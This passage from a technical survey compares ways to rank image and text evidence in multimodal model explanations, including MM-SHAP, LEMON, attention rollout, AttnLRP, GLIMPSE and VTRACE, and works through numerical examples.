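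$$\lVert E_n(\dots,x_m+\eta_m,\dots)-E_n(x)\rVert\le L_{n,m}\lVert\eta_m\rVert .$$

Agarwal gives one example of the problem, using a photograph of a white dog lying beside a bicycle. A small change to the picture left the model's caption unchanged but reordered the concepts scored by the explanation, putting "memes" above "puppy" and "labrador". Stability alone doesn't make an explanation useful, because an explanation that is identical for every input satisfies both inequalities. Stability has to be combined with a requirement like modality influence, which such an explanation would fail whenever removing a modality changes the output enough.

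The requirements do not force scores to be comparable across modalities. Agarwal defines the complete explanation as a union of separate explanations, $\mathcal E(x;f)=\bigcup_m E_m(x_m;f)$. Multiplying all the image scores by ten does not change which regions are highlighted, and Agarwal leaves the constants $L'_m$ and $L_{n,m}$ open, so larger constants can accommodate the change. Two maps could therefore satisfy every formula without showing whether a region mattered more than a word.

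Agarwal offers no benchmark for the requirements, but calls for synthetic tasks in which each modality's true contribution is known. In *GridVQA-X* (2026), Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, including Agarwal, later trained a model to use a planted shortcut, but they compare explanations with known objects and do not test the three requirements. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) had already proposed a more direct check on comparisons between modalities. The check sums the positive values in each modality's heatmap and correlates the totals with Shapley values for whole modalities, computed from test accuracy.

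### Merging scores from separate runs

Agarwal wants researchers to stop relying on unimodal techniques for multimodal models, but the argument doesn't fully support this for methods that measure changes in the output. Lyu and colleagues run LIME on one modality at a time, but both runs explain the same number, the logit of one class (its raw score before conversion to a probability). A weight of 2 for a region and a weight of 1 for a word are both estimated changes in that logit, so they can be ranked in one list. Grad-CAM values and SHAP values cannot be merged this way, because they measure different things.

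In the bad-breath example, merging the separate scores gives the same order as the joint attribution. With only two players the order is always the same, because for both the image and the text, the credit by removal exceeds the Shapley value by half the interaction.

With more units, double counting can change the order. Suppose region A adds 30 points by itself, while region B and a word add 40 points only if both are visible:

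| Unit | Separate runs | Joint Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| region A | 30 | 30 |
| region B | 40 | 20 |
| word | 40 | 20 |

The separate runs rank region A last and the joint values rank it first, so even the two image regions swap order. The separate scores sum to 110, although the output rises by only 70. They correctly show what happens if region B is covered and everything else stays visible, since the output then falls by 40, but they are wrong as shares of the output. Yuan and colleagues adjust only the totals for image and text, so the order within each modality stays the same.

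Showing the image and the text in separate displays has little to do with either scaling or double counting. Qin and colleagues repeat Agarwal's warning about isolated explanations, but they use two displays even for their joint scores. Both displays need to use the same divisor. Dividing all four scores from the opening table by 0.9 puts the words at 0.56 and 1.00 and the regions at 0.01 and 0.02, so the heatmap is almost blank.

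## How can masking both modalities together produce one ranking?

Dividing image and text scores by the same number makes sense only if both measure the same thing. Joint masking meets this condition by putting all image and text units into one set, hiding random subsets, and recording the same model output each time. It then scores each unit by its effect on that output and sorts the scores into one ranking.

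Separate runs skip every input that hides part of the image and part of the text at once. In the bad-breath example, these are three of the eight rows in the table of model scores. Joint masking can use them too, so it accounts for the mouth adding 53 points on average when the word is visible but only 23 when it is hidden. The mouth's score in the joint ranking is the average of these two figures, 38. "Breath" scores 25 points on the same output, so the two can be ranked together, although hiding a region and hiding a word may not be comparable interventions.

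Two methods show how this works in practice. MM-SHAP estimates Shapley values, while LEMON fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does.

### How MM-SHAP scores patches and words

Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank developed *MM-SHAP* to measure how much a model relies on each modality. Earlier tests removed or swapped one modality and measured the drop in accuracy. This fails when the task is to decide whether a caption matches a picture. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a picture of a dog will probably also reject it for a blank picture, so its accuracy does not drop and the image appears unimportant. Accuracy also cannot show which inputs a model used when its answer was wrong. MM-SHAP therefore explains the model's output score, whether or not the answer is correct.

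The units are text tokens and square image patches. The longer the text, the more patches the image is divided into, so that the two modalities have similar numbers of units. Most examples had 16 patches. The number of patches can affect the balance between the modalities. The markers that a model adds to separate sentences or to collect information for classification always get a score of zero because they belong to neither modality.

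MM-SHAP hides a text token by replacing it with the model's own mask token, and hides an image patch by setting its pixels to zero before the model processes the image. LXMERT uses an object detector to turn the image into a set of feature vectors, and the vector for one object can contain information about its surroundings. Removing an object's vector after detection could therefore leave traces of the object in other vectors. Masking the pixels first avoids this, but the detector has to run again for every mask. One image-caption pair took 15 seconds with LXMERT, compared with 3 seconds for CLIP.

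*Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026) applies Shapley values to speech recognition from sound and video. It works at the later stage, scoring either the vectors that the audio and video encoders produce or the tokens that a language model receives from them. A vector for one moment may already include information from neighbouring moments, so its score can't be attributed strictly to that moment of the recording.

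An image and caption of typical length together have about 40 units, which gives more than a trillion possible masks. MM-SHAP randomly samples $2p+1$ of them, where $p$ is the number of units, so it uses 81 masks for 40 units. Revealing 40 units one by one in a single order takes 41 model runs, so 81 runs are about enough for two orders.

Such a small sample can change the ranking. With only the first two of the six orders in the bad-breath example, "breath" gets 40 points and the mouth 20, although the true values are 25 and 38. Parcalabescu and Frank used ten times as many masks for the individual examples they displayed. They argue that averages over a dataset don't need the extra masks, because the errors average out. This is true of signed scores, but the modality share uses absolute values. If a unit has no effect and two runs estimate it at +1 and −1, the average score is 0, but the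 average absolute score is 1. Sampling errors therefore increase the apparent contribution of units that have no effect.

The formula printed in *MM-SHAP* also differs from the Shapley value by a constant factor. It divides by $(n-1)!$ for $n$ units, while the standard version, which *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) restates, divides by $n!$. The printed formula would give the mouth, "breath" and the hair scores of 114, 75 and 9, three times the correct values. The ranking stays the same, and the factor cancels out of the modality share.

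### The modality share

MM-SHAP adds up the absolute Shapley values $|\phi_j|$ within each modality and divides by the total:

$$\Phi_T=\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|,\qquad \Phi_I=\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|,\qquad \text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T+\Phi_I}.$$

T-SHAP is the text's share and V-SHAP is the image's share, so the two add up to 100%. In the bad-breath example, the text has 25 of the 66 points, so T-SHAP is 38%.

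The share uses absolute values because it is meant to measure how active each modality is, whichever way it pushes the output. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) gives the same reason for using them to compare audio with text. Absolute values prevent positive and negative scores from cancelling, but they also hide the direction of an effect. If an image region scores +10 and two words score +20 and −20, the text gets 80% of the total, although the two words together do not change the output.

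The direction of a unit's effect can be the most informative part of its score. In one example from *MM-SHAP*, the photograph shows a phone and a thumb, but an altered caption wrongly mentions a keyboard. The word "keyboard" correctly lowers the match score of one version of ALBEF, another image-text model, but raises it in CLIP and LXMERT. The share treats an increase and a decrease of the same size as equal, so only the signed unit scores reveal the mistake. A ranking by absolute value has the same weakness unless it also shows the sign.

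A modality can also have a large share without having any unit near the top of the ranking. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, used one binary mask over video frames and words to explain answers to multiple-choice questions. They blacked out hidden frames and replaced hidden words with blank space. They then computed the modality share, and a second measure that compares the average absolute score per unit. The difference is large for VideoLLaMA3, a model that received up to 180 frames, on 50 questions about first-person videos:

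| | Video | Question | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Share per unit | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The video as a whole contributed about twice as much as the question, but an average frame contributed much less than an average word in the question. Someone who saw only the top ten units of a joint ranking could therefore easily conclude that the video hardly mattered. Accuracy fell by 26 percentage points without the video, 6 without the question and 48 without the answer options, which supported each part's share of the total contribution.

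### Text and image shares in older models

Parcalabescu and Frank first applied MM-SHAP to models from 2019 to 2021: CLIP, LXMERT and four versions of ALBEF fine-tuned for different tasks. ALBEF encodes image and text separately, then mixes them in cross-modal layers. The table gives the average percentage of the attribution that fell on the text. VALSE is a benchmark that pairs correct captions with slightly altered, incorrect versions. The figures here are for the correct captions.

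| Model | Matching caption | Random caption | VALSE | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3 | 52.9 | 50.7 | – |
| LXMERT | 35.5 | 62.8 | 41.9 | 51.5 |
| ALBEF (four versions) | 56.6–64.1 | 54.3–62.8 | 56.0–62.4 | 66.7 (one version) |

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether such models relied more on text or on images. These results suggest that the answer depends on both the model and the input. On VALSE, CLIP relied on both about equally, LXMERT relied more on images and ALBEF relied more on text. LXMERT's text share rose from 35.5% to 62.8% when a random caption replaced the matching one. Shares also varied between examples, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

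CLIP's split of close to 50% between image and text may partly reflect its task. Its output is a similarity between an image and a text, and Shapley values split the credit equally whenever an output needs both inputs.

The shares had almost no correlation with accuracy. When the captions involved counting small numbers, LXMERT preferred the correct caption over the altered one in 69.2% of cases. In a harder version, where the correct numbers were large and the wrong ones small, this fell to 42.6%. The text share barely changed, from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank see this as evidence that the share measures something accuracy does not. The share can also remain stable and balanced when the model performs badly.

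### Extending MM-SHAP to models that write answers

CLIP and LXMERT give one score per image and text, but a model that writes its answer produces a probability for every token. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the method to such models. Each input unit $j$ now has one Shapley value $\phi_j^t$ for every output token $t$. They convert these into ratios and average them over the $T$ output tokens:

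$$r_j^t=\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i|\phi_i^t|},\qquad \phi_j=\frac1T\sum_t r_j^t .$$

The modality share then uses the absolute values of these averages. The first step gives every output token the same total weight, so a word like "the" counts as much as the word that contains the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank consider this fair but do not claim it is the best choice.

Averaging can also hide an effect. If a region has a ratio of +0.4 for one output token and −0.4 for the next, its average is zero, and it drops out of both the share and the ranking. The music study avoids this by taking absolute values for each output token before adding them. However, it does not convert them to ratios first, so output tokens with larger Shapley values have more influence on the result.

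Parcalabescu and Frank tested four models with 7 billion parameters each, released between October 2023 and August 2024. The prompts were longer than the captions in the earlier study, so the image grid usually had 36 patches. These are the text shares, in per cent, for 100 questions from VQA v2:

| Model | Answer | Explanation after the answer | Reasoning before the answer | Accuracy of the answer |
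|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87 | 63 | 61 | 72 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97 | 69 | 71 | 39 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89 | 84 | 83 | 61 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85 | 83 | 83 | 86 |

The accuracy column is for answers the models gave without reasoning first. Text had the larger share throughout, but the image's share was larger when a model explained its answer than when it gave the answer. For two of the models, the difference was more than 20 percentage points. Parcalabescu and Frank report that the image's share grew further when the model reasoned before answering, but on these VQA questions that was not true of LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral.

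A model with a text share of 97% may still have used the picture, because the text includes the instructions as well as the question. The multiple-choice prompts in the same study end with the words "The correct answer is". Hiding those words can lower the probability of an answer letter even though they contain no information about the picture, and this effect counts toward the text share. The higher text shares in the newer models may therefore partly come from the prompts.

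The method was also slow. Comparing the unit scores for an answer with those for its explanation took about 7 minutes per example, and about 25 minutes for the LLaVA-NeXT models, which process each image at five resolutions.

### How LEMON samples and weights its masks

LEMON, from Qin and colleagues, extends LIME to all modalities at once. It divides the input into units, such as superpixels for the image and words for the text, and numbers all the units from 1 to $K$. It records each unit's modality and draws random masks $z\in\{0,1\}^K$, each of which determines what is hidden in every modality. For the VQA experiments, Qin and colleagues drew 800 masks per explanation and recorded the model's score for the target answer for each mask.

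The linear model should fit best near the original input, so each mask needs a distance from it. LIME-style methods can simply count hidden units, but this works poorly when the modalities differ in size. With 40 regions and 8 words, hiding the entire question would count the same as hiding 8 regions, a fifth of the image. LEMON instead computes the fraction of hidden units in each modality separately:

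$$d_m(z)=\frac{\text{hidden units in modality }m}{\text{all units in modality }m}.$$

Random masks make this fraction vary more for a modality with few units. LEMON therefore divides each modality's fraction by its interquartile range, the width of the middle half of its values across the sampled masks. If each unit has an even chance of being hidden, the interquartile range is 0.25 for the 8 words and 0.10 for the 40 regions. Hiding one word then adds $(1/8)/0.25=0.5$ to the scaled distance, and hiding one region adds $(1/40)/0.10=0.25$, so a word counts twice as much as a region. Without the scaling, it would count five times as much.

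The total distance $D(z)$ is a weighted average of the scaled distances, with equal weights for the modalities by default. The weight of a mask in the regression is

$$\pi(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the median distance over all the masks. A mask at the median distance thus has a weight of $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, compared with 1 for the original input. LEMON can also choose the modality weights for each example. It tries several combinations and keeps the one whose linear model best predicts held-out masks, with a penalty if only a few masks have any real weight.

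### The sparse group lasso

LEMON then finds the intercept $\beta_0$ and the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi_i\bigl(y_i-\beta_0-z_i^\top\beta\bigr)^2+\lambda(1-\rho)\sum_m\tau_m\lVert\beta_{g_m}\rVert_2+\lambda\rho\lVert\beta\rVert_1 .$$

Here $N$ is the number of masks, $y_i$ is the model's output for mask $z_i$, and $\beta_{g_m}$ contains the coefficients of modality $m$. The first term is the weighted squared error that LIME also minimises. The other two terms are penalties that keep the explanation short. The number $\lambda$ sets their overall strength, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, divides it between them.

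The last term, the lasso penalty, adds up the absolute values of all the coefficients. It shrinks the coefficients towards zero and sets weak ones to exactly zero, which removes many units from the explanation. The middle term, the group lasso penalty, uses the length of each modality's coefficient vector, $\lVert\beta_{g_m}\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_{j\in g_m}\beta_j^2}$. It can remove a whole modality at once, but when used alone it normally keeps every unit of any modality that stays. *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2010) combined the two penalties so that a regression could drop both whole groups and single members of the groups it keeps.

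The factor $\tau_m$ corrects for group size. If 40 regions and 8 words all have equally strong effects, the vector for the regions is longer because it has more entries, so the group penalty would be less likely to remove the image. LEMON therefore multiplies the penalty by $\sqrt{p_m}$, where $p_m$ is the number of units in the modality. Whether a modality is kept then depends on the typical size of its effects (their root mean square), not their number. A second factor in $\tau_m$ raises the penalty for modalities whose units rarely change between visible and hidden.

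Before fitting, LEMON standardises each unit's column of zeros and ones to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, using the mask weights. Qin and colleagues do this to make coefficient sizes comparable. Before any penalty, a unit's coefficient becomes its effect on the output multiplied by the standard deviation of its original column, which is 0.5 if the unit is visible half of the time and 0.3 if it is visible 90% of the time. For example, a region and a word might each lower the output by 10 points when hidden. If the masks hide the region half of the time and the word 10% of the time, the region scores 5 and the word 3. Standardised scores are therefore comparable across modalities only if the masks hide regions and words about equally often.

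The unit score is the absolute coefficient, $a_j=|\beta_j|$, and the modality score is the group norm, $A_m=\lVert\beta_{g_m}\rVert_2$. LEMON's heatmaps can show each coefficient's sign in colour, but the sign does not affect the ranking.

### A small example with two regions and two words

If we add a second word, "person", to the bad-breath example, there are sixteen possible masks. We assume that "person" raises the score for "yes" by 2 points whatever else is visible. Weighting all the masks equally simplifies the arithmetic, because the columns are then uncorrelated and each standardised coefficient is half the unit's average effect.

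In this case, the minimum has a simple form, which Friedman and colleagues give for uncorrelated columns. First, move each coefficient towards zero by $\lambda\rho$, stopping at zero. Then shorten the whole vector of each modality by $\lambda(1-\rho)\tau_m$, again stopping at zero. With $\lambda=2$, $\rho=0.5$ and $\tau_m=\sqrt2$ for both modalities, the amounts are 1 and about 1.41:

| Unit | Average effect | Standardised | After the lasso penalty | After the group penalty |
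|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouth | 38 | 19 | 18 | 16.6 |
| hair | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "breath" | 25 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 10.1 |
| "person" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The modality scores are 16.6 for the image and 10.1 for the text. "Person" has a score of zero even though it affects the model, so a zero in LEMON means that an effect was too weak to keep.

A stronger penalty can remove the whole text from the explanation. With $\lambda=12$, the lasso penalty subtracts 6 from each coefficient and leaves "breath" with 6.5. The group penalty is about 8.5, which is more than the length of the text's remaining vector, so "breath" falls to zero. The mouth keeps a score of 4.5. A reader might think the question didn't affect the model's answer, although "breath" had about two thirds of the mouth's effect.

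Penalties also distort the scores of the units that remain. The mouth's effect was 1.5 times that of "breath", but after the weaker penalties its score is 1.6 times that of "breath". LEMON can correct most of this distortion with a second regression on only the remaining units, using a much gentler type of penalty. This step cannot restore a unit or modality that has already dropped out.

For VQA, Qin and colleagues set $\rho$ to 0.9. This puts most of the penalty on individual units, although the $\sqrt{p_m}$ factor strengthens the group penalty for modalities with many units.

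### Two ways to order the same scores

LEMON's display ranks the modalities first and then the units within each modality. In the example, the image ranks above the text, so the mouth and then the hair appear before the word "breath", although the hair scores only 0.5 and "breath" scores 10.1. Sorting all the units in one list would put the mouth first, then "breath", then the hair.

Qin and colleagues test LEMON using the flat list and compare it only with other methods that rank image and text units together. Their deletion test removes the highest-scoring units first, regardless of modality. LEMON comes close to the best of the joint methods, but this result applies to the flat list and may not hold for the order used in the display.

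LEMON also has two measures of a modality's importance, which can rank the modalities differently. The display uses the group norm, but in the clinical experiments Qin and colleagues report each modality's share of the summed absolute coefficients, as MM-SHAP does with Shapley values. Suppose four image regions score 3 each and one word scores 7. The group norm is 6 for the image and 7 for the text, so the text ranks first. The sums are 12 and 7, so by that measure the image ranks first, with a 63% share. Compared with the sum, the group norm favours a modality with a few strong units over one with many moderate units.

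### Comparing the two methods

The Shapley value averages over every order of adding the units, so it gives as much total weight to masks that show only one unit as to masks that hide only one. It does not assume that the model is close to linear. LEMON gives more weight to masks that leave most of the input visible, and assumes that a short linear formula describes the model's behaviour on those masks.

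LEMON's scores for units that work together depend on how it weights the masks. Suppose a region and a word raise the output from 0 to 1, but only when both are visible. If all four masks have equal weight, the fitted line has a slope of ½ for each unit, which equals its Shapley value. If the weights fall so steeply that the mask hiding both units has almost no weight, the slopes approach 1. The scores then add up to twice the output, the same double counting that occurs when units are removed one at a time. If either unit alone is enough to raise the output to 1, steep weights move both slopes from ½ towards 0. Fitting image and text in a single regression therefore reduces double counting only to the extent that heavily masked inputs influence the fit.

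Both methods sample masks at random, so two runs on the same input can produce different rankings. Qin and colleagues measured this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The average correlation between repeated runs was 0.68 for LEMON and 0.72 for MM-SHAP on CLIP, and 0.60 and 0.69 on LXMERT. LEMON's rankings also vary because a slightly different sample of masks can change a weak unit's score from a small value to zero, or the reverse. Qin and colleagues suggest using more masks, taking the median over several runs, or keeping only the units that get a nonzero score in many resampled fits.

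MM-SHAP also benefits from more masks, but how many it needs depends on the number of units. Pollard and Wray used 5,000 samples per explanation, and their experiments took about 7,200 GPU hours in total. They chose 5,000 after comparing smaller samples with one of 10,000 and finding that the error had begun to level off at that size. However, they ran this check on a model that received only 10 frames, so it does not show that 5,000 samples are enough for a model that receives 180.

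In principle, LEMON does not need fewer model runs than MM-SHAP. With 40 units, MM-SHAP uses 81 runs by default and LEMON uses 800. For their displayed examples, Parcalabescu and Frank used ten times MM-SHAP's default, which at 40 units is about as many runs as LEMON uses. MM-SHAP's default grows with the number of units, but it would pass 800 only at 400 units. Qin and colleagues nevertheless report averages of about 96,000 runs for MM-SHAP and 2,700 for LEMON on CLIP, and neither figure follows from these settings.

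## How can a model's internal signals be put on one scale for image and text?

Joint masking takes dozens to thousands of model runs per explanation. Reading the model's internals takes far fewer, often one forward and one backward pass for each output token. Recent vision-language models seem to make joint ranking easy, because image and text tokens form one sequence of vectors with the same width and pass through the same layers. In each layer, a single table of attention weights covers both modalities, so one could rank the tokens by sorting the row for the answer.

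The attention weights of patches and words in the sorted row would not be comparable. Suppose a patch has a weight of 0.02 and a word has a weight of 0.10. If the patch's vector raises the answer's score by 5 per unit of weight and the word's vector raises it by 0.5, the patch adds 0.10 and the word adds 0.05, so the patch contributes more despite its lower weight. The number of tokens matters too. If 176 patches share 60% of the attention and eight words share 40%, the average patch has a weight of about 0.003 and the average word 0.05, so words will probably fill the top of the list. Information also mixes between tokens as they move through the model. By the middle layers, the vector at the position of "breath" may contain information about the mouth, so attention to that position may partly be attention to the image.

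Integrated Gradients puts all scores in units of the model's output, but the scores also depend on a reference input that replaces text and images in different ways. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applies the method to text and image tokens at the first block of the language model, using padding tokens in place of the user's text and a black image in place of the picture. A dark object may differ so little from the black image that it scores low whatever its role in the answer. Words don't have this problem, because padding doesn't obviously resemble some words much more than others.

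### Following attention through the layers

One attention layer shows only one step of the mixing. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, follow it through all of them. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. Chefer and colleagues multiply every weight by the gradient of the target output with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads:

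$$\bar A=\mathbb E_h\bigl[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\bigr].$$

A running table $R$ records how relevant each token is to every other token. It starts as the identity matrix, because at first each token contains only itself, and every layer updates it:

$$R\leftarrow R+\bar A R.$$

For example, suppose a model has two layers and reads its answer from a special classification token. In both layers, $\bar A$ has an entry of 0.2 from the mouth to the classification token, 0.3 from "breath" to the classification token, and 0.5 from the mouth to "breath". After two layers, the relevance of "breath" to the classification token is 0.6. The relevance of the mouth is 0.55, with 0.4 from its direct links and $0.5\times0.3=0.15$ through "breath".

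In VisualBERT, an early model that puts both modalities in one sequence, the classification token's row contains a score for every image token and every text token. That is a joint list, at least in form. LXMERT keeps its modalities apart for longer and needs several tables. The text scores come from a table $R^{tt}$ that starts as the identity. The image scores come from a table $R^{ti}$ that starts at zero, and each cross-attention layer adds

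$$(\bar R^{tt})^{\top}\,\bar A\,\bar R^{ii}$$

to it. In the matrices with bars, Chefer and colleagues rescale the accumulated self-attention so that every row sums to 1, and then add the identity. They do not rescale in this way when they update the text table. Part of the gap between an image score and a text score in LXMERT therefore comes from the bookkeeping and not from the model.

Chefer and colleagues tested their method by removing tokens from one modality at a time, so they did not need a common scale. They computed relevance for 10,000 questions from the VQA dataset and measured accuracy as they removed tokens. LXMERT kept most of its accuracy after they removed more than 80% of the image tokens, starting with the least relevant. This is good evidence for the ranking of image regions against each other, but it doesn't show how any region should rank against a word. The method also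 discards negative products, so it cannot mark a word as evidence against the answer.

### Dividing the output backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides those shares again, until it reaches the input. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out rules for transformers, the type of network behind most recent language and vision-language models. The rules aim to keep the total constant from layer to layer:

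$$\sum_i R_i^{\,l-1}=\sum_j R_j^{\,l}.$$

In a linear layer, each input gets a share of a neuron's relevance in proportion to what it contributed to the neuron's value. If a neuron has a relevance of 20 and its value of 10 consists of 7 from a patch and 3 from a word, the patch receives 14 and the word 6. Attention also multiplies attention weights by the vectors they apply to, and AttnLRP splits the relevance of each product equally between the two factors. For the softmax function, which turns match scores into attention weights, AttnLRP uses a linear approximation whose constant term absorbs some of the relevance.

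A conserved total looks like the answer to the scale problem. If all relevances add up to the output, a patch with 4 and a word with 2 are parts of the same quantity. But a method can divide the same total in many ways. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show this with the product $y=x_1x_2x_3$, where the inputs are 2, 3 and 4 and the output is 24. A network can compute it in two equivalent ways, and equal splitting gives different scores:

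| Order of multiplication | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose $x_1$ came from the image and the other two numbers from the text. The image's share would be 25% in the upper row and 50% in the lower one, although the two networks produce the same output for every input. Shapley values with zero as the replacement give each number 8, so the image's share would be a third. Achtibat and colleagues prove that an equal split is the Shapley value for a single product, but a chain of such splits does not always give the Shapley value for the whole calculation.

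You and colleagues also compared LRP with the effect of removing one input at a time in BERT, a text-only model. An LRP variant that treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the vectors they multiply agreed better with removal than AttnLRP did. This is weaker evidence against AttnLRP than the regrouping example, because removal counts joint effects more than once, as it does for the three factors above, where the removal scores sum to 72.

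Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on language models and image classifiers, but not on a model that takes both text and images. They found visible noise in the image classifiers but none in the language models, so they used a different rule for the image classifiers' linear layers. Many vision-language models contain both kinds of network. The same rules apply to every item in the ranking if propagation stops at the visual tokens, but if it continues to the pixels, the image scores also depend on the rule chosen for the vision encoder. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP to score tokens in multimodal language models and, like Achtibat and colleagues, does not pass on the relevance that belongs to constant terms, so that relevance is lost. According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier LRP methods for transformers also break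 conservation because they ignore positional encoding, the information about each token's position. Image and text may lose relevance in different proportions.

### One table and two maps in GLIMPSE

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) adapts the approach of Chefer and colleagues to models that write whole sentences. The image, the prompt and the generated answer form one sequence, and one relevance table covers all of it. GLIMPSE gives more weight to heads and layers with strong gradients, and also to later layers. The extra weight for later layers is a setting that Shen chose, and removing it lowered the rank correlation between GLIMPSE's heatmaps and human attention maps from 0.25 to −0.17.

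The table has one row for each generated token, and GLIMPSE condenses these rows into an image map and a prompt map. It uses different weights for the two maps. For modality $m$, the weight of generated token $t$ is

$$\beta_t^{(m)}=\frac{p_t\,w_t^{(m)}}{\sum_k p_k\,w_k^{(m)}},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to the token. In the image map, $w_t$ is the token's average relevance from the prompt, and in the prompt map it is the token's average relevance from the image. Shen wants the image map to favour words that address the question, and the prompt map to favour words with support in the picture.

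If a generated token has a weight of 0.6 in the image map and 0.2 in the prompt map, a patch and a question word that are equally relevant to it, at 0.5, gain 0.30 and 0.10 respectively. The two sets of weights happen to cancel in the averages, so the ratio of the average patch score to the average prompt-token score is the same as if GLIMPSE had weighted both maps by probability alone. The weights can still change how a particular patch compares with a particular word. Shen does not make that comparison, since GLIMPSE displays a heatmap and a coloured question, and the deletion and insertion tests cover only image patches.

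### The cases behind VTRACE

VTRACE, which Yuan and colleagues published in September 2026, is designed to rank image patches and text tokens in one list. One of its motivating cases is the earlier example of a model that correctly counts two dogs in a picture. Two existing methods, IFR and FlashTrace, put no image patch in their top ten for that example. IFR measures how much the input contributes directly to the answer. FlashTrace also follows contributions back through the model's written reasoning, but only for a limited number of steps. The model needed the picture to count the dogs, so a top ten without image patches is hard to accept as an account of its evidence. The example alone doesn't show how many patches the top ten should contain.

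In another case, the relevant evidence is a police officer's cap. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and information about the cap reaches the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Yuan and colleagues ranked the cap among the image's 176 patches in three ways:

| Paths counted | Rank of the cap |
|---|---|
| direct contribution only | 164th |
| strongest path only | 51st |
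| all paths | 2nd |

The list contains only patches, so the cap's low rank in the first two rows can't come from the balance between image and text. VTRACE therefore has to both find evidence that travels through many weak paths and put the resulting image scores on the same scale as the text scores, which it does in three stages.

### Subtracting what a modality has in common

VTRACE first measures how much each token contributes directly to each later token. In layer $\ell$, attention head $h$ turns source token $i$ into a vector $f_i^{(\ell,h)}$. The attention block then changes the vector of a later token $j$ by

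$$\Delta_j^{(\ell)}=\sum_h\sum_i \alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)}f_i^{(\ell,h)},$$

where $\alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention weight. A simple score for token $i$ would be how far its vector points in the direction of this change. The trouble is that all image tokens may have a large component in common, and all text tokens another. VTRACE therefore subtracts $\mu_i^{(\ell,h)}$, the average vector of all input tokens in the same modality as token $i$:

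$$\tilde f_i^{(\ell,h)}=f_i^{(\ell,h)}-\mu_i^{(\ell,h)}.$$

An invented case with one layer, one head and equal attention weights shows the effect. The change at the later token has length 1 and direction $(0.6, 0.8)$:

| Token | Vector | Score before subtraction | Score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| patch A | (10, 1) | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| patch B | (10, −1) | 5.2 | 0 |
| word A | (20, 1) | 12.8 | 0.8 |
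| word B | (20, −1) | 11.2 | 0 |

Before the subtraction, both words outrank both patches simply because text vectors have a larger common component. Afterwards, patch A ties with word A. (Patch B and word B come out at −0.8, which VTRACE sets to zero.) The full formula averages over all $L$ layers:

$$W_{ij}=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\Bigl[\sum_h\alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)}\bigl\langle\tilde f_i^{(\ell,h)},\Delta_j^{(\ell)}\bigr\rangle\Bigr]_+}{\lVert\Delta_j^{(\ell)}\rVert_2}.$$

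The angle brackets denote the inner product, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero, so $W$ contains no evidence against an answer. $W$ also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between attention blocks. According to research that Achtibat and colleagues cite, these layers store much of a language model's factual knowledge.

Subtracting what all patches have in common can remove the information the model needed. For example, if the question is whether a scene is outdoors and every patch of the photograph indicates that it is, VTRACE removes the common component that carries the answer. Its third stage can give the image a large total again, but it distributes that total according to how the patches differ.

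### Adding up every path

The second stage uses $W$ to find indirect contributions. VTRACE divides $W$ by its largest entry to get $\widehat W$. An entry of $\widehat W$ is the strength of a direct link, and the strength of a longer path is the product of its links. Here is a small example in the spirit of the officer's cap, with invented numbers:

| From | To | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| cap patch | answer | 0.05 |
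| cap patch | "wearing" | 0.4 |
| "wearing" | answer | 0.5 |
| cap patch | "badge" | 0.2 |
| "badge" | answer | 1.0 |
| question word | answer | 0.3 |

The question word's direct link has a strength of 0.3, while the patch's has a strength of 0.05. The patch's strongest paths, one through each generated word, have a strength of 0.2 each, so the patch still ranks below the question word. Adding all three of the patch's paths gives $0.05+0.4\times0.5+0.2\times1.0=0.45$, which puts the patch ahead.

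A real sequence has thousands of tokens and far too many paths to list. Matrix powers do the counting, because $\widehat W^2$ contains the sums over all paths with two links, $\widehat W^3$ those with three, and so on. For a sequence of $T$ tokens, VTRACE computes

$$R=\sum_{\tau=1}^{T-1}\gamma^\tau\widehat W^\tau=(I-\gamma\widehat W)^{-1}-I .$$

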